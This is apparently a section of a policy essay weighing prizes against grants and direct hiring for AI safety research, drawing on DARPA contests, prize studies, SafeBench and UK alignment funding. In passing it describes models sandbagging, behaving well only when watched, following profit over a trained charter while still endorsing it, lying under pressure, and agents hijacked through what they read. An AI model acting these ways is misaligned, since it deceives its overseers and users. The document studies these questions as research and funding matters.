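DARPA's races for driverless vehicles have a longer record. After no vehicle finished the 2004 desert race, DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and held another race in 2005. Nearly 200 teams applied, five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University won. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city with traffic and paid $2 million to Carnegie Mellon University, $1 million to Stanford and $500,000 to Virginia Tech. In total, DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes for the three contests.

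The leading teams spent large sums to compete. Press reports put Carnegie Mellon's budget for the 2004 race at around $3 million, three times the prize, with much of it from sponsors. The university's vehicle went farther than any other but covered less than eight miles. For the 2007 race, DARPA helped finance development, as it did in the AI Cyber Challenge, by offering 11 teams contracts worth up to $1 million each. If they all received the full amount, DARPA spent three times as much on these contracts as on that year's prizes.

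Google began its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's winning team. When Google announced the project in 2010, Thrun wrote that it had gathered some of the best engineers from the DARPA races. They included Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team; Mike Montemerlo, who had led Stanford's software work in 2005; and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle. The project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, worked on Stanford's 2007 entry.

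Delaney cites the races as an example of prizes bringing diverse talent into a field, which is partly true. A team from a Louisiana insurance company came fourth in 2005, and Levandowski was not part of an established robotics laboratory. But Thrun and Urmson were already roboticists at leading universities. The races gave them a shared goal and a public test, and let Google easily see who could build a working vehicle.

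The races also show that a prize's benefits can differ widely from what its sponsor intended. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles be able to operate without a crew by 2015. The military missed it by a wide margin. So far, civilian passengers and Google's shareholders have gained more from the technology than the armed forces that paid for the races.

### Contests meant to find alignment researchers

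Alignment contests have been much smaller and easier to enter. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's non-profit, held one on "eliciting latent knowledge". This is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would look just as good to people. In the center's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could fool the cameras, so the owner wants the AI to reveal whether the diamond is still there.

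The center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed solution that its researchers could not defeat with a counterexample they already had. Entrants needed no compute and could write a proposal in their spare time. The center received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The main prizes averaged about $7,800, and more than a quarter of the proposals earned money, a far higher share than in most contests.

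The center was pleased by the number and quality of the entries, and some contained ideas that were new to it, but it said that most explored approaches it had already considered. Much of the value therefore had to come from the people it found rather than their research. One early winner, Sam Marks, was a doctoral student in mathematics who later joined Anthropic to work on interpretability. One career is not enough to tell whether the prize made the difference, since someone interested enough to write a winning proposal might have entered the field anyway.

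AI Alignment Awards, which received 118 entries, was also meant to find new people. One winner, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, has since published several papers on how to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down. The contest can't be given all the credit, because the prize rewarded one piece of work, and Thornley also held a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in 2023, the year of the award, that paid for months of work.

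Neither organiser seems to have published a count of how many entrants found jobs in alignment or were still working on it a few years later, so the cost of recruiting through a contest is very uncertain. The Alignment Research Center's contest spent about $27,000 in prize money per recruit if it brought in ten people who would otherwise have done something else, and $274,000 if it brought in one. Only the lower figure would be a bargain compared with a researcher's annual salary. Neither figure includes the time the center's researchers spent reading proposals.

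Austin Chen, who argued in an August 2026 comment on Delaney's essay that finding entrants matters more than a large prize pool, gives a small example of hiring through a contest. The forecasting company Manifold ran an essay competition with the newsletter ChinaTalk, which Chen thinks then hired the winner as an editor. Chen adds that Dwarkesh Patel's recent essay prize also aimed to find talent. An essay is a good test for an editor's job because it is a sample of the work. For the same reason, a contest to find interpretability researchers should probably require a small interpretability project, and one to find theorists should require a proof or a proposal.

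Chen also mentions that prizes can help people get visas. Applicants for some American visas for people of exceptional ability can cite awards and experience judging others' work as evidence. A modest prize could therefore be worth much more than its cash value to a researcher who wants to move to a country with more safety jobs. The citizenship and residency rules for US federal prizes would exclude many of these people.

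Chen's argument about money applies better to the alignment contests than to the AI Cyber Challenge. A prize of a few thousand dollars is enough for a proposal that takes a weekend, so publicity and a quick reply probably attract more entrants than another $10,000 would. A project that requires 15 people to give up their other work for a year needs a large prize, and the sponsor should pay some of it early.

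### When outsiders solve the problem

*Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) is the best-known evidence that contests find unexpected people. It covers 166 scientific problems that companies posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could submit a solution for a cash reward. More than 12,000 scientists took part. Reviewers did not know who had written each submission, so a famous name or university gave no advantage.

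Jeppesen and Lakhani asked participants how far each problem was from their own field and compared the answers with who won. People whose expertise was further from the problem were more likely to win. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's position outside the inner circles of science. They argue that both kinds of outsider bring methods that specialists in the field haven't tried.

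In an earlier paper on the same problems, published in 2007, Lakhani, Jeppesen and two others found that participants solved about 30 percent of them, although the companies' own laboratories had often failed to do so. Winners reported spending an average of about 74 hours on their solutions, and nearly three-quarters said they had drawn at least partly on something they had developed before. A chemist who has already met a similar problem in another industry can win with two weeks' work, while a newcomer to the subject would have to start from nothing.

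This finding and Myers's study of biomedical grants can both be true, because outsiders may be less likely to enter but more likely to win once they do. Myers studied scientists choosing projects that would take years, and distance made them less likely to apply. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied people who had already chosen to work on a problem for a few weeks, and distance made them more likely to succeed.

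The results probably exaggerate how well outsiders would do on an average problem. Companies tended to post problems that their own specialists could not solve, which left out those that ordinary expertise could handle. Outsiders who entered a contest far from their own field may also have had a particularly good idea, while specialists entered more routinely. The companies could also describe each problem in a page or two and test the answer in a laboratory.

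Some safety problems can be stated clearly enough for outsiders to attempt. A sponsor could post a mathematical conjecture about corrigibility, or a model with a hidden trigger, and let a statistician or a chip designer work on it. Outsiders would have more trouble with a problem that nobody has yet stated clearly, because they would not know which apparent solutions the field has already rejected. The Alignment Research Center reduced this difficulty by publishing a long report that explained why earlier approaches had failed, but many of the proposals it received still repeated old ideas.

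### Is the public paying for lab recruitment?

If labs and large technology companies hire the best entrants, a government that pays for a contest may be doing their recruiting for them. The companies learn who is good without paying for the test, and the sponsor loses the people it wanted to keep. This happened when Kim moved to Microsoft and when Google hired from the driving challenges.

The saving on recruitment itself is probably modest. Recruitment agencies often charge 20 to 30 percent of a new employee's first-year pay. If 20 people from the AI Cyber Challenge joined companies at $1 million a year, and the contest saved employers a $250,000 fee on each, the public subsidy would be $5 million, about a sixth of the purse. The true figure could be higher if the contest revealed people whom no agency would have found, or lower if the companies already knew them. Kim, whom Microsoft hired,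 was already well established and worked part of the time for another large company. Georgia Tech (2025) describes Kim as a vice president of Samsung Research at the time of the victory.

The more serious loss is the person's future work, and how much is lost depends on the new job. If a contest winner joins a lab to make its models more capable, a sponsor who wants more safety research loses that person's work. A winner who joins the lab's safety team may do more good than before, since some of the most important work requires access to a frontier model's internals. But this person can no longer criticise the lab as freely or publish everything, so a government that wanted independent scrutiny would lose some of it.

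If a sponsor requires entrants to publish their work, it can keep some of the benefit no matter who hires the winners. DARPA made the finalists publish their systems, so Microsoft could hire Team Atlanta's members but could not stop others from using what they had already built. This requirement works best when the result is finished software or a proof. It protects the sponsor much less in a contest for essays or early ideas, where most of the value lies in what the entrants do afterwards.

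Stories about individual winners can't show how large the loss is, because talented people get job offers with or without a prize. A better test would compare entrants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The two groups would likely have similar abilities and plans, so a later difference in their careers would probably come from the prize. The test would need to track for at least five years where each person works, what they work on, and how much of their work is public.

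If narrow winners and narrow losers joined labs at the same rate, winning would not be the reason they joined. If winners joined more often and then left safety research, the objection would be right. If they joined more often but stayed in safety, a sponsor would have to decide how much it values independence. The comparison would still miss the contest's effect on people it drew into the field without awarding them a prize, since the losers had entered too. To measure that effect, the study would need a group who considered entering but did not, perhaps because they heard about the contest after the deadline.

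The AI Cyber Challenge is too small to answer this question, because only seven teams made it past the semi-final cut-off. Contests with hundreds of individual entrants, such as the Alignment Research Center's, are large enough to give at least a rough answer. A sponsor could ask entrants for permission to contact them once a year, which would cost very little compared with even a $100,000 purse.

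## Do prizes signal importance and set research agendas?

Prizes can also influence researchers who never enter them. Announcing a prize signals that a subject matters, and the rules define which problems within it count. The sponsor of a corrigibility prize could ask for a proof about an idealised agent or for a test of whether today's models let people switch them off, and the two would require quite different research. A prize could therefore draw attention to the right subject but direct researchers to the wrong problem within it.

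### Do subjects grow after a prize?

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 recognition prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. They then matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate in each of the ten years before the prize, on six measures including papers, citations and new researchers.

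The effect is the gap that opens up after the prize:

Δ = log(prizewinning topic) − log(average of its five matches)

Ten years after the prize, Δ for papers was 0.335, meaning that prizewinning topics were producing about 40 percent more papers a year than their matches (e^0.335 ≈ 1.40). They also had 33 percent more citations, 37 percent more new entrants and 47 percent more star scientists (the most-cited 5 percent of a discipline). Some scholars had expected the opposite, because a prize can suggest that the best work on a subject is over. These figures are averages, and only 60 percent of prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches.

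Committees don't choose topics at random, so Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal. A committee may recognise a promising idea before it shows up in publication counts, and the topic would have grown without the prize. The timing gives some reason to suspect this, because the extra growth begins the year after the prize, and researchers who change subject because of a prize would often need longer than that to publish.

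Research funding doesn't seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues could check grants from the US National Institutes of Health for 2,853 of the topics. These topics received no more of this money than their matches before the prize, and the amount stayed flat afterwards, yet the prizewinning topics grew faster than their matches. Other funders may have behaved differently, and companies provide much of the money in AI.

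About 45 percent of the prizes paid cash. After Jin and colleagues controlled for other features of the prize and its winner, paying cash was associated with a 1.9 percent increase in citation growth, compared with 5.3 percent for specialising in one field. The association was stronger for the recency of the winning work. Work that was more recent by one standard deviation was associated with a 14.6 percent increase in citation growth and a 13.8 percent increase for new researchers. If these links are causal, the Corrigibility Research Fund is well designed, since it rewards the current year's work on a single subject.

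### Medals and cash for farm machinery

Some of the best evidence on inducement prizes comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which offered cash and medals for new machines at its annual shows and usually announced the prizes a year ahead. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) compared 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 with British patents. They sorted the machines into 12 categories and tested whether a category attracted more entries and patents when the Society offered more for it. They also counted patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, since few owners would pay that for a patent with no value.

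From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its best prizes through a fixed three-year cycle: machines for tillage and drainage, then for cultivation and harvesting, then for preparing crops for market and food for cattle. It had set this order in 1855, so it couldn't skew the comparison by moving prizes to categories where inventors were already making rapid progress. Inventors are also unlikely to have had their good ideas on the same three-year cycle.

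| Change in the rotation years | Doubling the cash | One more gold medal | One more gold medal, allowing for cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | +12% | +144% | +11% (could be chance) |
| All patents | +0.8% | +16% | +12% |
| Renewed patents | +1.5% (could be chance) | +23% | +15% (could be chance) |

Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals mattered more than cash, though the evidence is stronger for patents than for entries. The Society tended to offer more money when it also offered a gold medal. Controlling for this removes most of the medal's estimated effect on entries, although with a different set of controls the medal still raises entries by 89 percent. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years with surviving prize lists, so a few contests could account for much of the result.

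Outside the rotation years, neither medals nor cash had a clear effect on patents. Brunt and colleagues trust the rotation years most and suggest the fixed timetable gave inventors longer to prepare. A sceptic could reply that if the Society had favoured fast-moving categories in the other years, its prizes should have looked more effective then.

The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. Over the whole century, doubling the number raised entries by 23 percent, while a higher average value went with slightly fewer entries. The increase may be partly because more prizes gave inventors more contests to enter.

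Winners typically received about a third of the price of a single machine. They could also advertise the Society's approval, which buyers had reason to trust because the judges tested machines on working farms and withheld prizes when nothing was good enough. In 1877 the judges withheld the gold medal for sheaf-binding machines, then awarded it a year later to an improved model from the American inventor Cyrus McCormick. The testing that gave the medals their value was expensive. By 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year, whereas the Society's cash prizes averaged roughly £150 per show over the century.

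The best evidence that prizes signal importance comes from inventors who never entered. In the rotation years, a gold medal in a category was associated with 36 percent more renewed patents among these inventors. They had no chance of winning, so they may have taken the medal as a sign of where farmers wanted better machines.

### Can cash buy prestige?

The two studies mostly agree about the effect of prize money. Jin and colleagues compared prizes that pay cash with prizes that don't, while Brunt and colleagues compared larger and smaller prizes offered by one society. Both found that cash helps a little but other features of a prize matter more.

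But neither study shows how cash affects a first-year prize from an unknown sponsor, so neither refutes Chris Leong's reply to Delaney that money can help a new prize gain prestige. Jin and colleagues took their prizes from Wikipedia, so all the prizes were already fairly well known. They also adjusted for how many people viewed each prize's page. If cash makes a prize famous and fame attracts researchers, the 1.9 percent leaves out that part of cash's effect. The agricultural society was already established, having held a royal charter for 16 years when the rotation began.

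A new sponsor may therefore need to offer a prize large enough to get noticed, while an established one would probably do better to spend extra money on careful judging or more awards.

### What happened to SafeBench's winners

SafeBench is a useful test of agenda-setting because its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, hoped that academics and companies would adopt the winning benchmarks. Its eight winners of April 2025 test different things:

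- **Cybench:** whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking challenges.
- **AgentDojo:** whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent through the material it reads.
- **BackdoorLLM:** how vulnerable models are to hidden triggers.
- **CVE-Bench:** whether an agent can exploit real flaws in web applications.
- **JailBreakV:** whether tricks that make text models break their rules also work on models that accept images.
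- **Poser:** whether researchers can use a model's internals to detect that it behaves well only when it might get caught.
- **SAD:** what a model knows about itself and its situation.
- **BioLP-bench:** whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Frontier labs have since reported results on at least four of them in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Elon Musk's company xAI has used all four, as xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) show:

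| Model | Date of card | AgentDojo (attacks that succeeded) | BioLP-bench | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 2% | 47% | 43% | – |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 33% | – | 53% | – |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | – | – | – | 39.8% |

OpenAI has also used CVE-Bench, which has its own section in the May 2026 system card *GPT-5.5 Instant*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges and solved each of them in all ten trials. Anthropic judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models lists four other hacking tests in its contents and none of SafeBench's winners.

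Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models master benchmarks within months, though the designers expected the tests to last for years. A sponsor who rewards a benchmark may therefore have only a year or two of influence over what labs measure.

The prize probably had little effect on the use of Cybench. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic and the American and British AI safety institutes were already using Cybench when it won. AgentDojo was also already well known, and its co-developer Invariant Labs had presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. The prize is more likely to have influenced the use of BioLP-bench and CVE-Bench, since these cards came out after the award.

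But xAI is also connected to the contest through its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks (Fortune, 2025), who is a director of the Center for AI Safety and one of SafeBench's four judges. Hendrycks also co-wrote three tests that did not win SafeBench: WMDP, on knowledge useful for making weapons; VCT, on virology; and MASK, on honesty. xAI reported a version of all three for every model in the table, which it did not do for any SafeBench winner. Hendrycks's advice, or the tests' usefulness to xAI, explains these choices at least as well as the prize does.

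xAI did not report the other four winners for any of these models. Academics cite some of them, but a citation is weaker evidence of influence than a lab's decision to run the test. For Poser, a system card is the wrong place to look, because researchers use it to compare methods of catching deceptive models. Even so, the center had singled out Poser and SAD as the kind of unusual benchmark it wanted more of. The four that labs took up cover hacking, hijacking and biology, which were already among the labs' main safety concerns.

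Winning the SafeBench competition may have helped spread AgentDojo's approach of measuring an agent's security and usefulness together. The benchmark tests whether an agent completes its tasks as well as whether attackers can hijack it, so an agent can't get a good result by refusing to do anything. Dhanave (2025), in *AgentDojo wins the Center for AI Safety SafeBench competition*, welcomed the award as support for this approach. In these cards, however, xAI used the benchmark but reported only the share of attacks that succeeded, leaving out task completion.

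### Effort taken from other work

When a topic grows after a prize, other topics may shrink. In Jin and colleagues' study, 46 percent of the new entrants to prizewinning topics were publishing for the first time. The rest came from other topics, and many of the beginners would presumably have started on other topics without the prize. The study doesn't measure what those other topics lost.

Brunt and colleagues looked for such losses directly by following inventors who entered contests or took out patents more than once. Prizes in a category did not make these inventors significantly more likely to switch to it, so the prizes seem to have increased the total amount of invention. But some inventors may have held back finished machines until the right year of the rotation, and others may have patented machines only because they were about to show them to competitors. Either would raise the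 number of patents without any more invention.

AI safety is also a much smaller field than Victorian engineering was. If only 20 people can do a certain kind of research and a prize attracts five of them, other projects that need the same skills lose a quarter of their potential researchers. This helps the field if the prize problem is more important than those projects, but hurts it if the sponsor chose the problem because it was easy to judge.

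Prize agendas can also become outdated. By the 1870s the agricultural society found that progress in some categories had stalled. It partly blamed the rotation, which treated all kinds of machinery much the same, and went back to choosing categories by need. An AI contest with a fixed three-year plan would probably become outdated faster.

### Working to the scoring rule

Entrants concentrate on whatever the judges score. The agricultural society made its scoring harder to exploit by testing machines in realistic conditions and, from 1847, keeping the public out until the judges had finished, partly to prevent cheating. Judges could also reward useful machines that nobody had anticipated. The society announced 205 silver medals in advance but awarded 498.

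An AI developer can train a model on a public test thousands of times, as labs may have done with ARC-style puzzles. Training on a safety benchmark can make a model look safer than it is, and training on the published challenges in a test of dangerous abilities, such as Cybench, can make it a better hacker. A prize for building either kind of test can be worthwhile, but a prize for scoring well on one would reward this kind of training.

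Labs also choose which tests to report and how to run them. Attackers succeeded in 2 percent of AgentDojo attempts against Grok 4, whose instructions included a warning about attacks. The rate was 1 to 5 percent for the two versions in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and 33 percent for Grok 4.20. xAI did not explain the increase and had stopped reporting the test by August. It may have had good reasons, but a prize gives its sponsor no power to stop a lab from dropping a benchmark after a bad result.

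MASK measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie, and its results can depend heavily on the scoring rule. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 27 percent for Grok 4.20 and 1.9 percent for Grok 4.6, but between the two reports it changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The new rule may well be fairer, but readers can't tell from the two rates alone how much more honest the model became. If a sponsor had promised $1 million for a rate below 5 percent, the choice of rule could have decided whether anyone won.

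### Does a government's name help?

Neither study of prizes compares government sponsors with private ones. Jin and colleagues note that people generally consider the Fields Medal, which mathematicians award through their own international union, more prestigious than the US government's National Medal of Science. Specialists' approval may therefore count for more within a field than the state's. The agricultural society is an ambiguous case because it had a royal charter but was private and funded most of its own prizes.

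A private sponsor can attract entries. SafeBench drew about as many as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, by CyberScoop's count, with less than a hundredth of the money. DARPA asked for far more work, so the comparison doesn't show how much DARPA's name helps to attract entries.

Governments can send a stronger signal because they can say what they will later test, buy or require. Government institutes were among the first users of Cybench, and xAI used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, to run the benchmark on Grok 4. If that institute promised to use a winning benchmark on every frontier model it examined, a promise a non-profit couldn't easily make, labs would have a reason to prepare for the benchmark even if the prize money was small.

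That signal is valuable only if researchers expect the government to keep its word. Brunt and colleagues write that Parliament offered £20,000 in 1714 for a way to determine longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but a bitter dispute over the conditions delayed part of his payment until 1773. Priorities can also change with a new administration. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A doctoral student choosing a five-year research topic may reasonably discount an official signal that could disappear after an election.

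A government could cheaply measure how much its name helps attract entrants by sponsoring a prize jointly with a non-profit. The sponsors could randomly send each researcher one of two announcements, one naming the government first and the other naming the non-profit first, and compare how many recipients of each entered.

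## What else could a government buy with the same money?

A government could instead spend the prize money directly on researchers or compute. The table shows what the three reference purses would buy, using the pay levels set out earlier and OpenAI's compute spending of $50 billion a year. The last three columns show how many five-person teams could work on a prize for a year and break even on average, if all are equally able and one is certain to win.

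| Purse | Years of academic work ($150,000) | Years of lab work ($1 million) | Years of a top recruit ($25 million) | Days of OpenAI's compute | Postdoc teams | Academic teams | Lab teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6.7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $20 million | 133 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 50 | 23 | 3 |
| $100 million | 667 | 100 | 4 | 0.73 | 250 | 117 | 16 |

With $20 million, a government could pay for 133 years of academic work at $150,000 a year, 20 years of a typical lab researcher's time, or about ten months of one top recruit's. The same money would cover three and a half hours of OpenAI's compute spending, which is $137 million a day. If the government offered the money as a prize, a team of five academics would give up $850,000 in pay and compute to enter. At most 23 teams could enter before their average winnings fell below that amount.

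Those 23 teams contain 115 researchers. If the government hired academics directly and gave each the same $20,000 of compute, it could afford 117. A prize therefore buys almost as much work as direct hiring, provided that entrants judge their odds correctly and don't mind risk. A bigger difference is that the prize produces 23 attempts at one problem, while hired researchers could work on 23 different problems. The government would pay for every failure if it hired the researchers, whereas with a prize the 22 losing teams together lose $18.7 million of their own money.

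### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried paying in advance. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. That was more than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had put into technical alignment the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Another British agency, ARIA, had committed £59 million to a single programme called Safeguarded AI.

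New partners then raised the Alignment Project's total funding to £27 million (about $36 million). In February 2026, the UK government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The Alignment Project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus cloud computing, model credits and advice from AISI's researchers. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000 (about $600,000), enough to pay four academics for a year.

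About 7.5 percent of applicants won a grant, almost the same as the share of SafeBench entries that won a prize. But unsuccessful prize entrants have lost the time they spent doing the research, rather than just the time it takes to write a grant proposal.

The grants are less than a year old, but at least one has led to a paper. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to set rules for an AI agent whose aims and abilities are both unknown. An agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, and the three economists use this asymmetry to work out what incentives can make it do. One of their examples is sandbagging, in which an agent pretends to be less capable than it is.

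Grants also suit research that may only expose a method's weaknesses. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a popular proposal for making models behave well in situations their training didn't cover, which is to train them on many documents about the intended behaviour before the final stages of training. The researchers gave a model 190 million tokens about a charter of trading rules, then trained it on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 2 percent of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation.

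A prize for a working alignment method would have paid nothing for this result, even though it is useful to know that a method is fragile. The study also shows a limit of research outside the labs. Baines and colleagues had to rely on public information about the technique, and they acknowledge that frontier labs may do it differently.

AISI promised another round for summer 2026 when it announced the grants. It now says on the project's website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants. It gives no reason there, but by then several of the people who ran the project were leaving.

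### The Resolution grant

In June 2026 they and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn, founded a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it. A month later Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $160 million to it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026).

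Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. At $400,000 per person per year, the base grant would pay 60 people for four and a half years, or 270 person-years of work. The real figure will be lower because the grant also has to cover compute, offices and a small budget for grants to others. A government with the $100 million reference purse could probably run an organisation of this size for about three years.

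Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists Berkeley salaries from $236,000 to $930,000. Someone who can run a well-defined project normally starts at $236,000 or $346,000, and someone who can lead a larger area at $451,000. Most of this range is close to the salaries OpenAI and Anthropic advertise, but Resolution says it won't match the labs' equity. Anthropic's share awards average about $830,000 a year per employee, so a researcher who chose Resolution could give up more than half of a lab package.

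Some very good people accept that. Resolution's founders include Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured university post in mathematics to work on alignment. The founders considered joining a lab, which would have given them better access to models. They stayed outside partly because they might need to warn the public that alignment is failing, and partly because they think the labs' safety teams have settled on too few approaches.

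There is less evidence that the money can draw people out of the labs. The founders came from AISI and Timaeus. A later group of five works on agent foundations, the theory of how minds reason and pursue goals. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the group will continue research in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment non-profit. Gillen joined partly to see whether AI could speed up the work, and still thinks slowing the race to superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety research. So far the grant seems mainly to have brought together people who already worked on alignment and given them more money and compute.

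AISI's experience suggests that a government can recruit such people but may struggle to keep them. It advertised research salaries of up to about $190,000, less than Resolution's lowest salary for a research scientist in Berkeley. Pay may not be why the team left, since the founders emphasise scale and automation, but a government that wanted to compete would have to either get an exemption from normal pay scales or fund a non-profit.

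More money may not help much if everyone is hiring from the same small group. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams is a bottleneck, and admits that its own recruiting could make the shortage worse. Philanthropists may also have far more to spend soon. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the non-profit Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. If that money arrives, an extra $20 million from a government could mostly bid up the pay of people who would have done safety research anyway.

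### Prizes for people the labs haven't hired

Resolution doesn't plan to take on early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring. A prize could reach them and experts in other fields if the sponsor designed it for people with lower pay and little compute.

The sponsor could exclude lab employees, as Delaney suggested. Suppose ten postdoc teams compete against two lab teams, each five times as likely to win as each postdoc team. A postdoc team then has a 5 percent chance of winning and needs an $8 million purse to break even. Without the lab teams, its chance is 10 percent and $4 million is enough. But the sponsor would lose the ideas of the people who know frontier models best, and would have to decide who counts as an insider. Koh, for example, who co-wrote the paper on mechanism design, lists both Columbia University and Google DeepMind as affiliations.

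A stipend helps people who can't risk a year's pay far more than a larger purse does. On the earlier assumption about risk aversion, a team of postdocs with modest savings would need a purse of nearly $100 million to enter at one-in-ten odds. Paying ten such teams their full costs of $400,000 each would take $4 million and leave $16 million of the middle purse for results. But the sponsor would then pay for failures and have to choose the ten teams from proposals, which gives up much of the advantage of a prize. Compute credits also help experimenters, and an AI company may donate them, but they don't cover living expenses.

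AISI's Challenge Fund is partway between a grant and a prize. According to AISI's *Grants*, it awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on their milestones. The fund can stop paying if a project stalls. It accepts only academic institutions and non-profits, which can usually wait a month for their money, whereas someone working alone might not be able to.

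A sponsor can also choose problems that need little compute. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers can work on these, and many of them earn far less than lab researchers. Without the compute bill, a postdoc team costs $300,000, so a $20 million purse could support 66 teams instead of 50. The sponsor gives up most research on how large models behave, and may end up with a problem that is cheap to work on but not very important.

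### Paying for partial results

A government could also pay for each step towards a goal. This attracts people who can make one good improvement but can't solve the whole problem, and it gives them a reason to publish early. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) analyses contests in which every improvement becomes public immediately and anyone, including an AI agent, can enter under any number of names.

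Ranked prizes are easy to exploit in such a contest. Suppose Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4 and Alice then raises it to 14 in two equal steps. If first place pays $600 and second place $400, Alice can submit the second step under another name and take both prizes. Zanolini and Le replayed one track of a real contest under its published $20,000 prize schedule and found that the winner of one period could have collected $9,600 instead of $6,000 this way. Giving all the prize money to the final leader is no better, because someone could copy Alice's work, add 0.01 to the score and win everything.

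They recommend a rule that other researchers had proposed for machine-learning contests. The sponsor fixes a price curve Φ in advance and pays

Φ(b) − Φ(a)

to whoever raises the best score from a to b. At $100 a point, Carol earns $400, Alice earns $1,000 and the copier earns $1. Nobody gains by splitting a step or inventing an identity, since the payments for small steps add up to the payment for the large one. The curve still needs some thought. In a contest to train a language model faster, a fixed price for each second saved would have given 85 percent of the budget to the first 10 of 91 improvements. A price based on proportional savings would have given them 43 percent.

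Partial payments work only if the sponsor can measure progress, which rules out much of alignment. Random variation in the measurements can also make a worthless change look like progress. When Zanolini and Le submitted a program whose only change was a renamed variable, a simple test accepted it as an improvement 8 times out of 20. They suggest charging a fee for each submission and basing payment on fresh test runs. Even then, total payments have no cap, and the sponsor's pot ended below zero in 35 to 42 percent of their simulated contests. A US agency would find that hard to manage because it must have the full purse before it announces a competition.

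*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) identifies the same weakness in bonuses for launching an innovation. When tests are unreliable, the bonus also rewards bad ideas that passed by luck. Giving innovators a share of the eventual gains and losses discourages this, but they can only be made to pay back so much. A safety sponsor could instead withhold part of an award until other teams had spent a year trying to break the winning method, though the wait would be hardest for poorer entrants.

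### Paying after the fact

A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a prize with no set target. A jury would award $10 million to whoever had done the most to make things go well in the previous year. In each of the next nine years, another jury would award $10 million for work done in that same year. Judging ten years of work this way would cost $1 billion. On the same schedule, the $100 million purse would allow awards of $1 million, and the $20 million purse would allow awards of $200,000.

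Regular awards of this kind can reach people working on problems that the sponsor didn't foresee, and reward a negative result like the one on midtraining. Later juries can correct the mistakes of earlier ones. But the sponsor gives up control over the subject and uses a lot of experts' time, and researchers have to support themselves until a jury notices them. If they could earn 10 percent a year on their money, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 39 cents to them today.

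### Why offer a prize at all?

Grant officers have to judge people before the work exists, while someone judging a finished proof needs to know only whether it is correct. AISI's reviewers assessed each proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. In its application guidance, AISI welcomed people who were just beginning to explore the field, and applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. But an unknown person with no institution and no publications has little evidence of capability to show a reviewer, however good the idea.

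The government also keeps its money if nobody wins the prize. It can then spend the unclaimed $20 million, for example, on something else, though the money may have sat idle for years. This protection is most valuable to officials who can't tell which proposals are promising. AISI needs it less because it employs alignment researchers.

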